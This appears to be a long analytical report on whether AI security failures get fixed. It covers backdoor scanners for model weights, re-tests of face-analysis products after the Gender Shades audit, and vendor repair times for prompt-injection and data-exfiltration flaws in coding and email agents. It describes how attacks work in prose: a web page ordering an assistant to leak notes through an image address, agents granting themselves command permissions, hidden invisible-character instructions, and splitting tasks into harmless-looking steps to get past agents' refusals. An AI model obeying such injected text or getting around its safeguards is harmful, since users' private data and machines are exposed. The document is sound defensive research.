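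Microsoft's comparison with two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, shows why independent tests matter. Both did worse on Microsoft's models than their designers had reported. ICLScan found a third of the backdoored versions of one model and none of the backdoored versions of another. Microsoft's researchers were testing competitors to their own method, so the comparison is not neutral, but the result is similar to that of the image defenses that failed when outsiders attacked them.

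Another group checked part of the scanner's premise in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), using a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run Microsoft's complete procedure, which uses a special opening marker and many generation settings. Still, a backdoor that responds to a theme instead of a fixed phrase may leave no repeated string for a scanner to find.

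Microsoft (2026) presented its work on the scanner as a step toward deployable detection but did not claim to have deployed it. It recommended using the scanner alongside other defenses. It also noted that the scanner needs access to a model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

### File formats and data origin

Some protections already in use address a different danger. An attacker can hide an ordinary malicious program in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model. Such files have appeared in public repositories, as Reese and colleagues mention. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its service for companies that build with AI. Many developers also publish weights in safetensors, a file format that stores numbers and no executable code.

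Malware scanners and safe file formats cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights. Backdoored weights look like any other large table of numbers to a scanner, and a safe format loads them unchanged.

Checking where training data comes from could stop some poisoning before training begins. Large datasets often consist of lists of web addresses, and some of the domains later expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content there, which developers then download as part of a dataset they trust. A developer could catch the change by comparing each download with a digital fingerprint recorded when the list was made, but this would not reveal a page that was already poisoned by then.

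Reese and colleagues recommend checking the origin of both data and models, but consider it impractical for one organization to vet everything it takes from outside. TrojAI's blind tests are of little use for judging these checks because the program concentrated on finished models. Outsiders also can't easily tell which developers do these checks, because companies publish little about how they collect data.

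### Whether anyone has found a real case

As of January 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an attacker had planted a hidden-trigger backdoor in a widely used model. Reese and colleagues wrote that such triggers were not appearing "in the wild". Researchers had run TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

The following cases are related, but none is a secret backdoor in a popular product. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter learns to treat as spam, and an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed how users might download a tampered model from a source whose name closely resembles a trusted one. Models with planted backdoors are also available for study. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines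 one such family, Gaperon, which contains triggers from pre-training that switch the language of the output.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a good backdoor would pass the usual tests and might escape the existing detectors. Attackers also might not bother planting one, because someone who wants a chatbot to misbehave can try a jailbreak or prompt injection today, without poisoning a dataset and waiting months for a company to train on it.

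### Judging a defense before the first attack

With most security problems, a company can compare the number of attacks before and after it introduces a defense. If there were no known attacks before, finding none afterward doesn't show that the defense works. The best substitute is a blind test like TrojAI's, ideally one that includes adaptive attacks. Even then, cryptographers have proved that there are some backdoors no practical test can detect.

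False alarms matter as much as missed backdoors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models in a repository have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. It would find about nine backdoors and raise about 100 false alarms. A scanner that reconstructs the trigger, as Microsoft's tries to, makes its alarms easier to check because someone can type in the suspected trigger and see what the model does.

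By these standards, backdoors in model weights remain an open failure more than nine years after *BadNets*. Researchers can detect many of the backdoors that other researchers plant, but nobody has shown that a deployed defense stops an attacker who is trying to evade it.

Reese and colleagues argue that defenders should prepare for backdoors early, even though companies could spend the money on failures that already harm users, because attackers will have more to gain as AI enters critical systems. Their case is stronger because an attacker could poison a web page long before anyone trains on it and use the trigger years later. By then, thousands of people might have copies of the model that its developer cannot recall. Souly and colleagues add that early publicity helps defenders because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, while the defender can inspect both the data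 and the finished model afterward.

This is a convincing argument for measures that also protect against accidents and ordinary sabotage, such as recording where data came from and limiting who can change a model's weights. It is less convincing for specialized detectors, which researchers have developed mostly against backdoors they designed themselves. Microsoft's scanner is worth trying because it requires no retraining and does not alter the model, but a clean scan does not prove that a model is safe.

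## Re-testing face analysis products after a public audit

Researchers measured an error in commercial face analysis products, published the results, and measured the same products again after the companies had updated them. Research on backdoors lacks this before-and-after comparison. The failure also involves no attacker, so repeating the original test is a fair way to check a repair.

### The first audit

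Gender classification software labels the face in a photograph as male or female. Companies sell it as an online service that developers build into their products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these services in April and May 2017: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii.

Tests using the usual photographs could easily miss a problem with darker skin. In two existing collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the auditors counted the three darkest types as "darker".

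The services classified 87.9% to 93.7% of all faces correctly, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the services were wrong about 47% of the time, which is little better than random guessing.

Photographs from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the difference. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits, but no men or lighter-skinned women. Skin color may still not have been the direct cause, since the software might have learned from too few examples of certain facial shapes or hairstyles.

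### The second test

On December 19, 2017, the auditors sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. *The New York Times* named them on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference two weeks later. The companies got a private warning first, as software makers often do from security researchers, and then a public comparison with their competitors.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test on August 21, 2018, with the same photographs. They added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

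| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | No test | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | No test | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. These counts seem to start from the private notice in December, because IBM already had results from its new version by the February conference. The releases came between two weeks and four and a half months after the newspaper named the companies, and the test that confirmed the improvement came a little over six months after the newspaper named them.

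Buolamwini and Raji reported that error rates on darker-skinned women fell by "17.7% - 30.4%". These are percentage points, so the proportional drop was larger. IBM's error rate, for example, fell 17.7 points from 34.7%, a drop of about half.

The benchmark contains about 271 darker-skinned women and roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. IBM's service misclassified about 94 of the women in 2017 and 46 in 2018, and one of the men each year. In 2018, its error rate for darker-skinned women was still about 65 times its rate for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft had almost closed the gap on these photographs, but the sample is so small that its true error rate on similar portraits of darker-skinned women could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 4%.

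The failure therefore counts as reduced at all three companies. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so none of them had to accept worse results elsewhere. This made the repair much more attractive commercially than adversarial training, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Whether the audit caused the improvement

In August 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's error rates on darker-skinned women were about as high as those of the named companies had been a year earlier, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Raji concluded that the audit had pushed the named companies to prioritize the problem, partly because none wanted to fall behind a competitor that was also named.

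One could estimate the effect of naming companies by subtracting the improvement at unnamed companies from the improvement at named ones over the same period. But nobody had measured the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017, so their improvement is unknown. Amazon's error rate might have stayed at 31% all year or fallen to that level from, say, 50%. Buolamwini and Raji acknowledged that they could not conclude how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

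The researchers chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and had some reason to work on it, which makes it a poor stand-in for a company that the audit had not affected.

IBM's improvement may have been under way already. In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said his team had worked on the new model for roughly eight to nine months, which puts the start around the time of the first test and well before the private notice. Puri said the model was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had checked it against the questions Buolamwini raised. A company has an obvious reason to deny that criticism forced it to act, but 66 days would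 have been a short time to collect half a million images and build a different neural network, the two changes Puri described.

The evidence that the audit had an effect is stronger for Microsoft, which released its update six months after the notice and cited the audit when announcing it. Megvii released its new version a day later but said very little publicly, at least in English, so the timing is almost the only evidence of its motives.

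The services already classified nearly all lighter-skinned men correctly, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly among the groups with many errors. The larger gains for darker-skinned women are therefore not strong evidence that the audit led to the fixes. Amazon's result is more informative, because it shows that a large company was still selling a service with this defect in August 2018, so the general progress of the technology had not removed it everywhere.

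The auditors told the named companies which group their software failed on and by how much, and gave them seven weeks' warning. Amazon and Kairos had no such measurements of their own products, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being publicly named from the effect of being given the measurements.

### Whether the companies tuned their products to the test

A company could have improved its score by training on the benchmark's photographs, and its software might then do no better on other faces. Accounts conflict on who had access to the photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru told readers of their paper where to download them, but Buolamwini and Raji stated that nobody had shared them publicly or with any company before the second test. Even without a copy, a company could have collected similar photographs from the parliaments' websites, and IBM made its own version of the test.

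IBM's remaining error rate of 17% is some evidence against tuning, since a company that had trained on those 1,270 faces would probably have scored better. Microsoft and Megvii scored very well, so their results don't provide the same evidence. Buolamwini and Raji recommended testing the products on a separate collection of faces to check for tuning.

### The objections to the measurements

As soon as the second study appeared, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called it misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. *Note to Press*, from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, set out the objections in more detail.

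One of them concerns confidence scores. Some services report how sure the software is of each label, and Amazon advised customers to accept only labels with at least 99% confidence when a mistake could harm someone. The auditors accepted every label. When IBM counted only labels above 99% confidence in its own version of the test, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 16.97%. (ITIF mistakenly gave 16.97% as the result of the first audit.)

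A high confidence threshold prevents some wrong answers by giving no answer instead. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that IBM's software reported nearly 100% confidence for lighter-skinned people, but as little as about 75% for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would therefore discard more of these women's results, and the service would often give them no answer. In 2017, Microsoft's and Megvii's customers couldn't apply a threshold because those services returned only a label, without a confidence score.

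The second test may also have understated the problem, because it left out any face that the software failed to find. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told the US Congress that she began this work after such a failure, when face analysis software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask.

ITIF's more important objection was that classifying a face is different from recognizing one. Recognition software compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, or searches a database for a match. ITIF argued that the police have no use for software that guesses a person's gender, and quoted an Amazon manager who said the two tools use different technology and different training data. Buolamwini answered that recognition is one of several face analysis tasks, and that others can do harm too, for instance if the police search video for people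 by skin tone.

ITIF was right that neither audit measured recognition. Later in 2019, however, the standards institute NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, some wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. African American women often had the highest rate of false matches. Buolamwini and Raji later cited this result as a reason not to assume that fixing gender classification had also fixed recognition. The distinction Amazon's defenders drew between the two tasks therefore also limits how much credit the other companies can claim for their updates.

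### After the second test

According to ITIF, Kairos updated its service in October 2018 and Amazon in November, before the second study appeared in January 2019. Amazon said its own tests of the new version found "no difference" in accuracy between ethnic groups, VentureBeat reported. Those tests are weaker evidence than a test by outsiders, and they measured something slightly different. Buolamwini and Gebru had grouped people by skin type because skin color varies so much within an ethnic group, and they had found the largest errors only by looking at skin type and sex together.

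Efforts to improve accuracy raised new problems of consent and surveillance. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM's contact with Buolamwini informed a new database of one million face images. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had chosen licenses that allowed reuse but had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that such audits can harm the people they are meant to protect. More accurate software can also make surveillance more effective, and Buolamwini had asked Congress to halt police use of face recognition until there were proper rules.

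In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, the companies went beyond updating their software. IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law on the technology. Two years later, Microsoft announced it would also retire the feature that infers gender from a face.

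IBM's improvements ended when it discontinued the product. It is hard to say whether Microsoft's and Megvii's lasted, because the August 2018 figures cover only one version of each service, and a later update could have brought some of the errors back.

### Which audits lead to change

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultants. They judged that AI audits fairly rarely lead to concrete results such as a redesigned product or a new rule. The academic audits with the most visible effects had publicly named a company or product and then drawn attention from journalists, activists or regulators. Audits also did better when they had a specific target and made specific demands, while whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company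 mattered less.

This fits the face analysis case but doesn't independently confirm it, because Raji is an author of both the second test and the review, and *Gender Shades* is one of the review's main examples. Birhane and colleagues did not calculate what share of audits led to a fix. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and they counted media coverage as one kind of impact. They rated journalists' audits as the most effective, but based this on two prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which are probably better than average at getting results.

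Many of the clearest successes in the review were withdrawals. The British government dropped an algorithm for grading school exams after a legal campaign. Journalists' reporting helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favored rich patients in cities. Facebook stopped using one of its tools for targeting housing ads because a settlement with the US Department of Justice required it to.

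An audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, achieved much less. HireVue hired the consulting firm ORCAA and decided what the audit would cover. Critics said the audit was too general to support any particular demand, and accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. The company did announce that it would stop analyzing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Outsiders had nothing like the parliamentary portraits to check whether HireVue's software had improved.

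## Vendor responses to reported prompt injection and data leaks

Attackers try to get around fixes for prompt injection, a problem the face analysis companies didn't face when they improved their software. Prompt injection also affects products that read people's email and run programs on their computers. Security researchers who find such flaws usually tell the vendor first, then publish the dates of the report and of any fix. These dates show fairly well how fast vendors fix a particular exploit, but less about the broader class of exploits.

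### How a web page can give an assistant orders

Suppose Maria has an assistant that can read her notes and browse the web, and she asks it for a bakery's opening hours. The bakery's page gives the hours, but it also contains a sentence with instructions for any assistant that reads it to add the user's latest note to the web address of the bakery's logo and load the logo from there. The assistant treats the sentence as a command, copies the note, a shopping list, into the address, and requests the logo from the bakery's server. The server logs every address that visitors request, so the bakery's owner can read Maria's shopping list.

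The mistake is possible because a language model receives Maria's question, its developer's instructions and the text of the web page as one series of tokens. Training can teach the model to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that it will follow only Maria.

A developer can train the model to read the sentence without obeying it, or add a second model that looks for suspicious text. The developer can also restrict the channel through which the data leaves. A product that refuses to load pictures from unknown servers, or asks Maria before contacting one, can keep her note from reaching the bakery even if the model obeys the sentence.

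The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination that makes such theft possible the "lethal trifecta": private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the theft, but many assistants need them all to be useful. An injected instruction may also get coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, to run an attacker's program.

### The Month of AI Bugs

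In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published almost one report a day on his blog, Embrace The Red, about flaws in AI products, mainly coding agents. On the series page, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he wrote that vendors had fixed many of the flaws but that some vendors had not responded. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering fifteen named products. The table gives the dates for seven of them.

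| Product | What an attacker could do | Reported to vendor | Fix available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amp | Run commands on the developer's computer | Early July 2025 | A few days later | A few days |
| Amazon Q Developer | Run commands on the developer's computer | July 4, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 13 days |
| Kiro | Run commands on the developer's computer | July 15, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | 17 days |
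| Cursor | Steal stored memories and passwords for other services | June 30, 2025 | July 29, 2025 | 29 days |
| ChatGPT Codex | Take over the agent's cloud machine | June 10, 2025 | None by August 2, 2025 | At least 53 days |
| Devin | Take over the agent's cloud machine and steal secrets | April 6, 2025 | None by August 6, 2025 | At least 122 days |
| ChatGPT | Steal chat history | October 2024 | None confirmed by August 1, 2025 | At least 9 months |

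Vendors had fixed the reported flaws in four of the seven products, or 57%, when Rehberger's posts appeared. Each product counts once, including Devin, which had three posts about flaws he reported on the same day. The delay runs from the private report to the release of a fixed version. Cursor's developers, for example, had finished their fix by July 7 but released it 22 days later, according to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*.

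The median delay for the four fixed products is 15 days, the midpoint between the delays for Amazon Q and Kiro. Including the three open cases raises the median to Cursor's 29 days, because all three had already been open longer than that.

These seven products are not a random sample of the series, and three others also received fixes. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that Anthropic fixed its coding agent in early June 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), dated July 1, lists the fixed version of an Anthropic tool that gives AI systems access to files. Microsoft fixed GitHub Copilot, for which stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives a publication date of August 12. Adding these three raises the share to seven of ten, but the remaining five products could raise or lower it. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) reviewed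 the first half of the series and found that "in an alarming number of cases" vendors had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days.

### What the fixes changed

Most of the fixes restricted what the agent could do without changing the model's judgment. Amazon Q asked developers for permission before running most commands but exempted some that it classed as harmless, including one that could start other programs. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that Amazon began requiring permission for that command. Claude Code similarly let commands that look up internet addresses run without approval, and those lookups could carry data out.

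Amp, GitHub Copilot and Kiro shared another flaw. Each agent could edit the file that listed the commands it was allowed to run, so an injected instruction could get the agent to grant itself permission. Sourcegraph, Amp's developer, fixed this within a few days, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. Two weeks later, Amazon released Kiro with the same flaw, and Rehberger exploited it that day, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*.

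AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud division, describes a fix that makes Kiro ask for confirmation in Supervised mode, but AWS does not promise the same protection in Autopilot mode. AWS also wrote that an attacker needed access to the user's local system to exploit the flaw. But Rehberger's attack needed only a comment in a source code file that the user asked Kiro to explain, and reading unfamiliar files is a large part of a coding agent's job.

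Cursor had to fix the same kind of leak twice. In the original leak, data escaped through a picture inside a diagram that Cursor drew in the chat window. Cursor released a fix in version 1.3, but 66 days later, on October 3, 2025, a second entry appeared in the public catalogue of software flaws. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), again describes data escaping through pictures in diagrams, in versions up to 1.6. The first fix therefore either left a route open or stopped working. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589* lists version 1.7 as the next fix.

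Boucher and colleagues showed in *Bad Characters* (2021) that characters invisible to people could make commercial language software misread a text, and they reported the flaws to makers of such software. Chatbot makers therefore had a public warning before ChatGPT existed. Four years after the paper, Rehberger used invisible characters to hide instructions from developers who would see the text. The makers of Amp and Amazon Q fixed their products, but Google's coding agent Jules was vulnerable when Rehberger wrote about it on August 15, 2025. Willison attributed this to Jules's underlying model, Gemini, which could read instructions that its user could not see.

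### Leaks from ChatGPT since 2023

Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 that an injected instruction could make ChatGPT leak data through an image URL. According to his *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024), OpenAI added a URL safety check that December, but only in the web version, so the iPhone app stayed vulnerable. In May 2024, he reported that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June, he combined the two flaws so that ChatGPT kept leaking data in later conversations, and OpenAI released a fix for the combined attack in September.

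A month later, Rehberger reported ways around the address check. The check accepted any address on a cloud storage domain where anyone can rent space and read the visitor log, so an attacker could control an accepted address. He had asked several times about a fix but had not heard of one when he published *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on Embrace The Red in August 2025. By then, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats, so the same leak exposed much more than it had in 2023. OpenAI may have been working on a fix, since Rehberger noticed that the company had changed part of the check.

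In 2026, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar leak in a newer OpenAI product, Codex for Everything. A malicious email could make Codex display a picture, which sent the contents of other emails to an online form. PromptArmor says in *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* that it reported the flaw on April 21 and that OpenAI has since fixed it.

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests ChatGPT can make instead of relying on the model's judgment. This protection also had a gap. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security firm Check Point found that a page shown in ChatGPT's preview window could open another window outside the restrictions and send chat data through it. OpenAI fixed this on September 18, and the details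 became public on November 5. The flaw was an ordinary web programming mistake, so OpenAI could correct it completely without making the model harder to fool. Nearly three and a half years after the first report, OpenAI was still closing routes through which ChatGPT could leak a conversation.

### Why vendors left some flaws open

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report on ChatGPT Codex as "Not Applicable" the day it arrived. The flaw affected only users who had turned on internet access, which was off by default and came with a warning. However, users who chose a ready-made list of 71 approved domains could reasonably have thought they were safe. That list included a cloud domain where an attacker could rent a server, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*.

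Cognition, the maker of Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's reports within days but did not answer his questions about a fix for more than 120 days. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a web page got the agent to download and run an attacker's program. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes several ways to extract data, including through Devin's browser and command line. Cognition seemed to have closed another route, since the link previews that leak data from some chatbots did not work when Devin posted to Slack.

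Willison argues that vendors mostly left a flaw open when closing it would have made the product much less useful. That explanation fits Devin, whose main attraction was that it could browse and run commands without supervision. It fits ChatGPT's address check less well, because removing a storage domain from a list of trusted sites has little effect on users.

Some reports fail because the vendor and the researcher disagree about the facts or about who is responsible for the problem. The security company Cymulate (2026) reported a flaw in the command-line version of Codex on February 19, 2026. OpenAI closed the report as "Not Reproducible" on April 28, although Cymulate had reproduced the flaw on several Windows machines, and the flaw was still unpatched on May 20. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported another Codex flaw. OpenAI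 reproduced the behavior but rejected the report as outside its reward program. When asked about a fix date, OpenAI replied that the flaw was not in the default product. The Zero Day Initiative published the flaw on April 28, 63 days after reporting it, with no fix available.

### Sixty-seven vendors of email agents

Rehberger chose his own targets, mostly well-known products from large or well-funded companies. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested a broader group of 63 applications in which a language model reads and manages a user's email. Their attack message imitated a technical notice from the mail system, so that the action the attacker wanted looked like routine maintenance. They tried 870 combinations of application, model and mail service, using made-up private data in their own accounts, and took control in every one after fewer than two attempts on average.

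Wu and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all 63 applications and of four software frameworks for building agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Those flaws were still unfixed at publication, and Wu and colleagues withheld the entry numbers so that attackers could not use them to find targets.

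Without the dates of the reports, it is impossible to say whether these vendors were slow or had only just heard of the problem. But about 71% of the application makers had not confirmed a flaw that affected every product tested, so a customer of a small vendor has less reason to expect a quick response than a user of Cursor or Kiro.

### Repairs that customers do not hear about

Even when a vendor repairs a flaw, it may not tell the people running older versions. The researcher Aonan Guan used text in software projects to hijack coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub and steal their access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid him, but none published a security notice or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4, paid $100 and expanded a section of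 its documentation. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid $500.

Automated scanners use the vulnerability catalogue to warn companies about outdated software, so a missing entry leaves some customers exposed to a flaw the vendor knows about. AWS released the first fix for Amazon Q on July 17, 2025, but decided against a catalogue entry and didn't publish its notice until October 7, 82 days later. Fixing a flaw without announcing it still protects users whose software updates automatically, and it gives attackers less information.

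### Two leaks that companies closed quickly

In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a strange repetitive request could make ChatGPT print passages it had memorized from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28, after waiting the customary 90 days. By early December, ChatGPT was refusing such requests. This fixed the exploit but not the underlying weakness, since the researchers had warned that blocking the request would not remove the memorized text.

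The other leak exposed part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models by sending ordinary paid queries. A model's final layer converts a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores therefore follow a pattern that depends on that layer, and with enough of them an attacker can work out its weights, up to a mathematical transformation. The attack relied on an option that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see detailed results. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

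In both cases, the company controlled the only copy of the service and could block the attack by restricting something that few customers needed. The vendor of an email agent has no such easy fix, because the product is meant to read messages from strangers.

### Repair times in ordinary software

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) measured repair times in 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days before it publishes a flaw. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for outsiders' reports about Google's Chrome browser was shorter, at 50 days in 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

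The four fixed products in Rehberger's series had a median of 15 days, which is shorter than both. This does not mean AI companies are better at security in general, because several of their repairs only added a confirmation or moved a command to another list, while a repair to an operating system may need testing on thousands of kinds of machine. Ordinary flaws in AI products can also take as long to fix as flaws in other products. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) records that a flaw in how Codex handled its configuration files was reported to OpenAI on June 2, 2026, and that the public notice of the fix followed 100 days later.

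The share of flaws fixed is harder to compare. Vendors fixed 93% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, far more than the four out of seven AI flaws. But one of the three open cases, ChatGPT Codex, had been open for only 53 days, and vendors often take longer than that to fix ordinary flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that, before some vendors gained access to a powerful AI model for finding flaws, vendors fixed only about 28% to 35% of Zero Day Initiative reports within 90 days. On this evidence, the AI vendors were not unusually slow, and they differed more in whether they accepted a report at all.

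The way flaws are reported also seems to affect whether they get fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported by programs that selected their reports carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programs covered different software and kinds of flaw, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

### Defenses against the whole class

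Developers now train models to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over any in a web page or an email. OpenAI described this approach in 2024 as an "instruction hierarchy". This training helps against blunt attacks. When Wu and colleagues inserted standard injection texts that openly told an email agent to do something else, only 4.58% to 8.13% of attempts succeeded.

Even a low rate gives limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each message had an independent 4.58% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 messages worked would be

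1 − (1 − 0.0458)^20 ≈ 0.61, or 61%

Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists a message once will often resist it again, but an attacker can also learn from failures, as Rehberger did with Amazon Q and Devin. The model in Amazon Q refused to download a suspicious program, and Devin at first refused to expose its files to the internet. He got past both refusals by breaking the task into steps that looked less alarming. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes how he did this with Devin.

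Wu and colleagues' attack, which imitated a mail system notice, succeeded in 73.5% of 480 controlled trials. The success rate was 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six models, and 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the least resistant. The researchers then repeated the attack with various defenses.

| Defense added to the email agent | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 73.5% |
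| General warnings or markers around the email's text | 71% to 73% |
| A language model that looks for suspicious text | 70% to 71% |
| A check that each action fits the user's task | 37.5% |
| Rules limiting which tools the agent may use | 26.7% |
| A check of the email's claims against the mail server | 0% |

The defenses that only examined or marked text hardly helped, while those that restricted actions stopped about half to two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The last defense queries the mail server to confirm, for example, that the mailbox is really full, then checks that the proposed action is a sensible response. Its perfect score should be treated with caution because Wu and colleagues designed it against their own attack and did not report trying to defeat it with a new one. The products they tested did not include such a check. This defense would also not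 stop an email that made no claim about the mailbox.

According to The Next Web, a January 2026 review of 78 studies found that every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection and that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time. Prompt injection therefore works less often with standard attack texts, but products remain highly vulnerable to attacks tailored to them.

Some products keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that holds private data. When ChatGPT opens a web page, the page is read by a separate model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories. The security company Tenable found that a page could get SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. The separation failed because text still passed freely between the two models. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and its notice, *OpenAI ChatGPT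 “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists no deployed solution. Anthropic also designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages to prevent leaks, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a flaw in it, according to Willison's collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter design, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and ordinary program code controls where outside data may go. Injected text can then corrupt data but cannot add steps to the plan. The design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance better than requests such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the agent has to read the messages to find out what to do.

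User confirmation is the most common protection in the coding agents, and it works only if users read what they approve. Users who are asked fifty times a day get used to clicking "yes". An agent that asks less often needs a list of actions that don't require approval, and Rehberger found several of his flaws in these lists. He recommended that vendors build the approval step outside the model and the chat, so that injected text cannot influence it.

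Developers do not claim to have a complete fix. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in his tests but could still trick it reliably. He hoped that better models would eventually need fewer confirmations, but said that for now people had to watch closely what the models do. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also doubts that a complete fix is possible. A company that deploys an AI agent should assume that somebody will fool it, and decide in advance which data it can read and where it can send that data.

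## Attack tests of jailbreak safeguards on successive models

In a jailbreak, unlike in prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Researchers have attacked successive generations of chatbots since 2022, and their results show that safeguards have improved, but much more for some kinds of request than for others.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

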